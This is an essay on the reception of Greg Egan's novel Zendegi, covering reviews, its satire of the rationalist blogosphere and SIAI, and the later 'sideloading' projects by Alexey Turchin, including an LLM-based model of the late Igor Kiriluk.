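Favorable reviewers mostly praised the characters. Letson, in Locus, thought the book took family life as seriously as laboratory life, and warned that when Egan writes about ordinary humans "he will break your heart". Miller, in Strange Horizons, found it less inventive than Egan's best-known work but a little more human, and called it "a powerful meditation on loss". Miller also noted that most of Egan's notorious lectures were now about Iranian history. Stuart Mayne (2010) found the characters deeper than in the earlier novels and less like proxies.

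Ned Beauman, writing in the magazine SFX, found *Zendegi* boring. Egan's *Distress* (1995) opens with doctors briefly reviving a murder victim so that he can name his killers, whereas *Zendegi* opens with a man asking his neighbour how to turn his records into MP3s. Beauman assumed that this scene was preparing for something later in the book, then decided that it wasn't. He was wrong, because the man who makes bad copies of his records goes on to make a bad copy of himself, a connection that both Letson and Maine saw. The scene can still be dull, though, and readers have to wait three hundred pages to learn why it is there.

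Beauman also called the book "strangely diffident", because "ambitions are deflated, breakthroughs happen to other people". This is a fair description of the plot, in which the Human Connectome Project succeeds without using Nasim's work and Martin's proxy fails. Beauman took these disappointments as signs that Egan's imagination had weakened during his years away from fiction, while Miller thought the book was about the proxy's failure. Miller's view seems right for Martin's half of the story but less convincing for the protests against the proxies, which do just tail off.

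Sauvé liked the Iranian setting and the credible characters, but thought Egan had padded a novella's worth of science fiction into a novel. He would have cut much of the first third and a good part of the adventures inside Zendegi. Those cuts would leave the technology intact but remove most of the scenes in which Martin and Javeed play together, and without them readers would have less reason to mind when the proxy turns out to be unfit for the boy. Sauvé called the book "a wholly average SF novel", and expected that to relieve some of Egan's readers and disappoint others.

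Voters in *Locus* magazine's annual poll nominated *Zendegi* for the 2011 Locus Award for best science fiction novel, which Connie Willis won with *Blackout/All Clear*.

Several readers also compared the book with Egan's earlier novels, in which uploading simply works. Sauvé called it a pessimistic contradiction of them. The blogger at Logos con carne, who read it in 2022, wondered at times whether Egan was repudiating them, but decided that Egan still thought uploading was achievable and was writing about how hard it would be. Nasim's verdict supports the blogger's reading, since she still admires the idea of uploading a complete person.

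### Caplan's blog and the artificial God

The novel's satire annoyed a small group of readers who had been among Egan's most devoted. Its first target is Nate Caplan, who tells Nasim that his IQ is 160 when he introduces himself in the first half of the book. As she tries to shut the door on him, he calls out the name of his blog, Overpowering Falsehood, "the number one site for rational thinking about the future".

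The second target is the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project. Its staff intend to build an artificial intelligence that can design a better version of itself, which will design a better one in turn, until a being with godlike powers emerges within weeks or even hours. Churchland, a billionaire who had hoped to be uploaded, decides to rely on this artificial God instead, because it would find such problems trivial. Fifteen years later, a spokesman for the project promises a "Class Three Emergent Godlet" within five years. Churchland dies disappointed, and the project turns his five billion dollars into "nothing but padded salaries and empty verbiage".

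According to Strange Horizons, Nasim usually calls the project "Bullshit Squared", and it competes with the Human Connectome Project for money. The joke matters to the plot because Nasim, who has spent years getting a simulated finch to sing, has to watch a fortune go to people who expect to skip that kind of work.

*Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* appeared on LessWrong, a rationality forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded, and named Egan's real targets. The novel's Overpowering Falsehood was plainly Overcoming Bias, the blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had set up. Its Bootstrap Project resembled the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), where Yudkowsky worked on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would remain safe for people even after it had far surpassed them.

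The post also pointed out how much Yudkowsky admired Egan. He had called *Permutation City* "simply the best science-fiction book ever written", and had written that a passage in *Diaspora* affected his entire train of thought about the Singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and transforms the world. One commenter corrected this, noting that Yudkowsky had cited the *Diaspora* passage as an example of something that shouldn't happen.

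A reviewer quoted in the post thought the satire was weak because Egan was too nice to be nasty and not a good enough mimic to be funny. The readers it was aimed at mostly took it calmly. One who had finished the book noticed that Nate Caplan and the Bootstrap Project are rivals, and found the portrait "funny flattering". Another guessed that the character was a blend of Hanson and his colleague Bryan Caplan. On Overcoming Bias, a comment thread about Egan drifted into an argument over whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was smarter.

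A more serious complaint, from one commenter, was that Egan had mocked his allies. Egan warns in the novel that people could do something terrible by building software modelled on the brain, and the commenter thought similar worries had drawn many people to the forum. The complaint is only partly right. Yudkowsky's institute mainly feared that a superintelligence might harm people, while Nasim comes to fear how people might treat a proxy, and someone could take either danger seriously without worrying about the other.

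Egan objected to these readers' ideas as well as their manners. He has pointed out that his 1988 Amiga could in principle run any calculation that his 2008 iMac could, given enough time and floppy disks, and he suspects that any being capable of abstract reasoning can likewise understand whatever another such being can. If so, a superintelligence would think faster than people but would understand nothing that they could not. In 2011 someone posting as Egan, presumably Egan himself, attacked Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the mathematician John Baez's blog. He accused them of attaching invented probabilities to "immensely unlikely scenarios" and adjusting the figures until their own projects came out as the best use of anyone's money.

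Readers on LessWrong had a good answer to the Amiga argument. Even if every mind faces the same basic limits, software might still leave people behind by thinking millions of times faster and copying itself at will. Egan's scepticism about machines also led him to at least one wrong prediction. In 2016, he was irritated that Google kept attaching other men's photographs to his name. He wrote on his website that it was laughable to think Google would ever use AI to make sense of information on the web, which its Gemini models now do routinely.

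The quarrel between Egan and his old admirers has continued since the book came out. *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"* discusses a story that Egan published in Asimov's magazine in 2024. In the replies, his old admirers are still trying to work out why he dislikes them, and one suggests the narcissism of small differences.

### A first step towards uploading

In *My review of Greg Egan's Zendegi at H+ Magazine* (2011), Giulio Prisco, an advocate of mind uploading, recommends the novel as a possible scenario for the technology's early years. In his account, Martin and Nasim only want a credible imitation for Javeed, but other people support them because they hope the work will lead to uploading and a kind of immortality.

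That is an accurate account of why Caplan pays. It also makes Virtual Martin sound like an early aeroplane, clumsy but a step towards something better, a view Nasim ends up rejecting. Unlike an aeroplane that crashes on its first flight, each early attempt at uploading would, if conscious, be somebody who could be wronged.

Prisco was rereading the first part of the novel during the Egyptian uprising of early 2011, and its resemblance to events there struck him. In the book, the government cuts off the internet and the phones, as the Egyptian government was trying to do, and people link their handsets directly to one another.

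Prisco writes that Martin asks Nasim to "upload him", although Prisco's next lines describe a more modest plan. A favourable early review in Gizmodo says the pair are trying to preserve a copy of Martin's consciousness so that his son "will always have his father", but Martin expects much less. Sympathetic readers seem inclined to describe the copy as more complete than Egan made it, and people did the same when they began to use the book's vocabulary for their own projects.

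### The word leaves the novel

In the early 2010s some LessWrong commenters borrowed the term "side-loading" when discussing cryonics, the freezing of a dead person's brain or body in the hope that future technology can revive them. A frozen brain preserves anatomy, perhaps imperfectly, and the commenters wondered whether people could also collect brain scans and recordings while alive, so that anyone rebuilding them would have something to check the result against. Such scans couldn't specify a whole mind, but they could rule out models that, for example, failed to react to a face the person had loved.

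One commenter brought up an experiment in which researchers scanned people watching film clips and reconstructed what they saw from the scans alone. The results looked like blurry but recognisable video. Another commenter explained that they were less impressive than they seemed, because the program built every reconstruction by mixing a few hundred YouTube clips in calculated proportions. If a person watched elephants walking past and one of the best-matching clips was a music video with captions, ghostly letters would float across the elephants in the reconstruction. Viewers on YouTube were already speculating that the letters were the subject's subconscious thoughts.

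The captions are a real-world counterpart to the donors' material that fills the gaps in Nasim's models. The viewers' mistake suggests that people who don't know the original person well may take the added material as that person's own.

### Turchin's model of himself

Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher on life extension, gave the word "sideloading" its current meaning. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) credit Egan's novel with the idea but also list a few earlier stories with similar ideas. They define sideloading as making a digital model of a living person and repeatedly improving it with that person's feedback, and they call the result a sideload.

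Turchin uses a large language model rather than a scanner. The model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and he gives it a very long prompt, the text it reads before it answers. The prompt begins with about thirty general rules for imitating somebody, followed by a file of facts, with the most predictive first. A person's age, birthplace and native language affect nearly everything they say. The name of Turchin's literature teacher matters only if someone asks for it, and phone numbers he has forgotten don't matter at all. He recommends starting with a hundred facts, or preferably five hundred. Further files contain old diaries and samples of his chat messages, so that the model can copy his style.

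Then he talks to it. If it gets a fact wrong, he adds the right one. If the tone is wrong, he adds a rule such as "be less rude", and tries again.

After about a month of this, Turchin estimated that his sideload got 70 per cent of facts about his life right and captured 20 per cent of his style and personality, which he calls the "vibe". He put the score near zero for brilliant insights, meaning new ideas that he might have had himself. He made these judgements himself, with some help from two friends. He was using 2024 models, many of which couldn't read his whole file of facts at once. He also estimated that he had written down only a tenth of the memories he could have recorded with unlimited time. The sideload did better than that in conversation because he knew which questions people usually ask and had already supplied the answers.

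Turchin and Sitelew acknowledge a further problem with self-testing. Someone who spends weeks deciding whether a chatbot sounds like them gets tired, and may start to sound like the chatbot. The score would then go up without the model getting better.

Some of the sideload's mistakes resemble those Nasim faced in the novel. It made Turchin more aggressive and vulgar than he is and invented crude memories for him, probably because the language model filled gaps with a stereotype of a Russian man his age. Virtual Martin's outburst could have had a similar cause, with a general model built from other people supplying a temper where the information about Martin ran out. On hard questions, Turchin's sideload also tended to answer like an ordinary AI assistant, with bulleted lists, rather than like Turchin.

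Turchin's method hardly counts as side-loading in Egan's terms, because it uses only what a person can put into words, while Caplan's definition depends on looking inside the brain as it works. Nor does it retrain the network, since all the corrections go into the prompt. But both methods begin with a model of people in general, then correct it towards one person while that person is around to help. One advantage of words over scans is that a father who says "never mind" when he is furious can write down that he was furious, provided he knows it and is willing to admit it.

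Turchin and Sitelew's summary of the novel is wrong on an important point. They write that the hero, Martin, tests his model inside a computer game and makes small adjustments "until it becomes indistinguishable from the original". Martin does test the proxy in Zendegi but finds it unfit to be left with his son, and Nasim never gets it to the point they describe. They also misspell Egan's name, so perhaps they were working from memory.

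The slip turns a story about the limits of checking a copy into one where checking succeeds. It also overlooks whom the copy has to fool. Turchin and Sitelew themselves mention an experiment with a language model trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing. Ordinary readers did no better than chance at picking out Dennett's real answers, but experts on his work did better. Javeed is like those experts because he knows Martin Seymour well.

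They are also inconsistent about what they have made. They call sideloading "the only technology for immortality that actually works as of 2024", but a few paragraphs later they write that a sideload isn't digital immortality. The second statement fits Turchin's scores much better.

Turchin put his sideload online and announced that both he and the sideload had consented to any experiments. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the sideload's consent was worthless, because anyone can rerun a chatbot until it agrees. That seems right, and a refusal would be just as easy to produce.

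### Igor Kiriluk

Kiriluk was a Moscow scientist and transhumanist who wanted to use technology to overcome ageing and death. He died suddenly in September 2022, aged 47, and a cryonics company preserved his brain. In January 2026 his closest friend dreamt that a sideload of Kiriluk telephoned to suggest celebrating his birthday. Turchin, who had wanted for some time to model a dead person, took the dream as his signal and started work.

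Turchin and his collaborators assembled about four thousand pages of private messages, scientific papers, and memories and recordings from Kiriluk's mother. Kiriluk had never kept a diary. Turchin then told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to play Kiriluk, and it gradually built a program of about 31,000 lines for the role. The program takes about 25 steps to produce each reply. It stores every conversation and restarts every half hour to plan its next actions. Most of the friends talk to the sideload through a private chat group. The program places "e-Igor" in a virtual garden with a ginger cat, which his mother asked for.

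The program also gives him Kiriluk's illnesses. One component selects symptoms for him to mention, from those of diabetes and varicose veins to the highs and lows of bipolar disorder. Nasim's rule about making a human being whole might seem to require including these illnesses, but it would also be an excellent reason to leave them out of paradise if there were any chance that e-Igor could feel them.

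Turchin doesn't claim the model is accurate. It often forgets things, and somebody has to correct its errors by hand every day. It keeps returning to the doctoral thesis that Kiriluk left unfinished. If a friend told an early version of e-Igor that one of Kiriluk's articles had come out months ago, it would accept this and then go on planning to finish the article. Claude Code added a separate file of current facts to override the old ones. Some of Kiriluk's friends recognise him in the result, and the friend who had the dream praised its style and slang. Others reacted badly, which Turchin attributes mostly to Christian belief or their views about consciousness.

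Kiriluk never agreed to the creation of e-Igor. His mother gave permission as the holder of his digital rights, and Turchin adds what he calls counterfactual permission, a guess that Kiriluk would have said yes. The guess has some basis, since Kiriluk was a transhumanist and some of his friends make sideloads. But Martin, in *Zendegi*, asked for his proxy, knew what it was for and was able to reject it. Turchin and Sitelew define a sideload as something made during a person's life and improved with that person's feedback, which Kiriluk can't give. His mother and friends can report when e-Igor doesn't sound like the man they knew, but they can't catch its mistakes about things he never told them.

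Kiriluk's mother talks to e-Igor in a private group and treats him as her son. One LessWrong commenter found this extreme and argued that e-Igor almost certainly feels nothing. The commenter pointed out that when Balzac wrote about a character weeping over a dead lover, he was also drinking coffee and thinking about his next sentence, and that a language model probably has an even simpler way of producing the words. Turchin agreed that today's sideloads don't have experiences as people do. He thinks the feeling comes from the person talking to the chatbot, who projects it onto the chatbot through empathy. If so, a bad sideload of Kiriluk puts his mother at more risk than anyone else.
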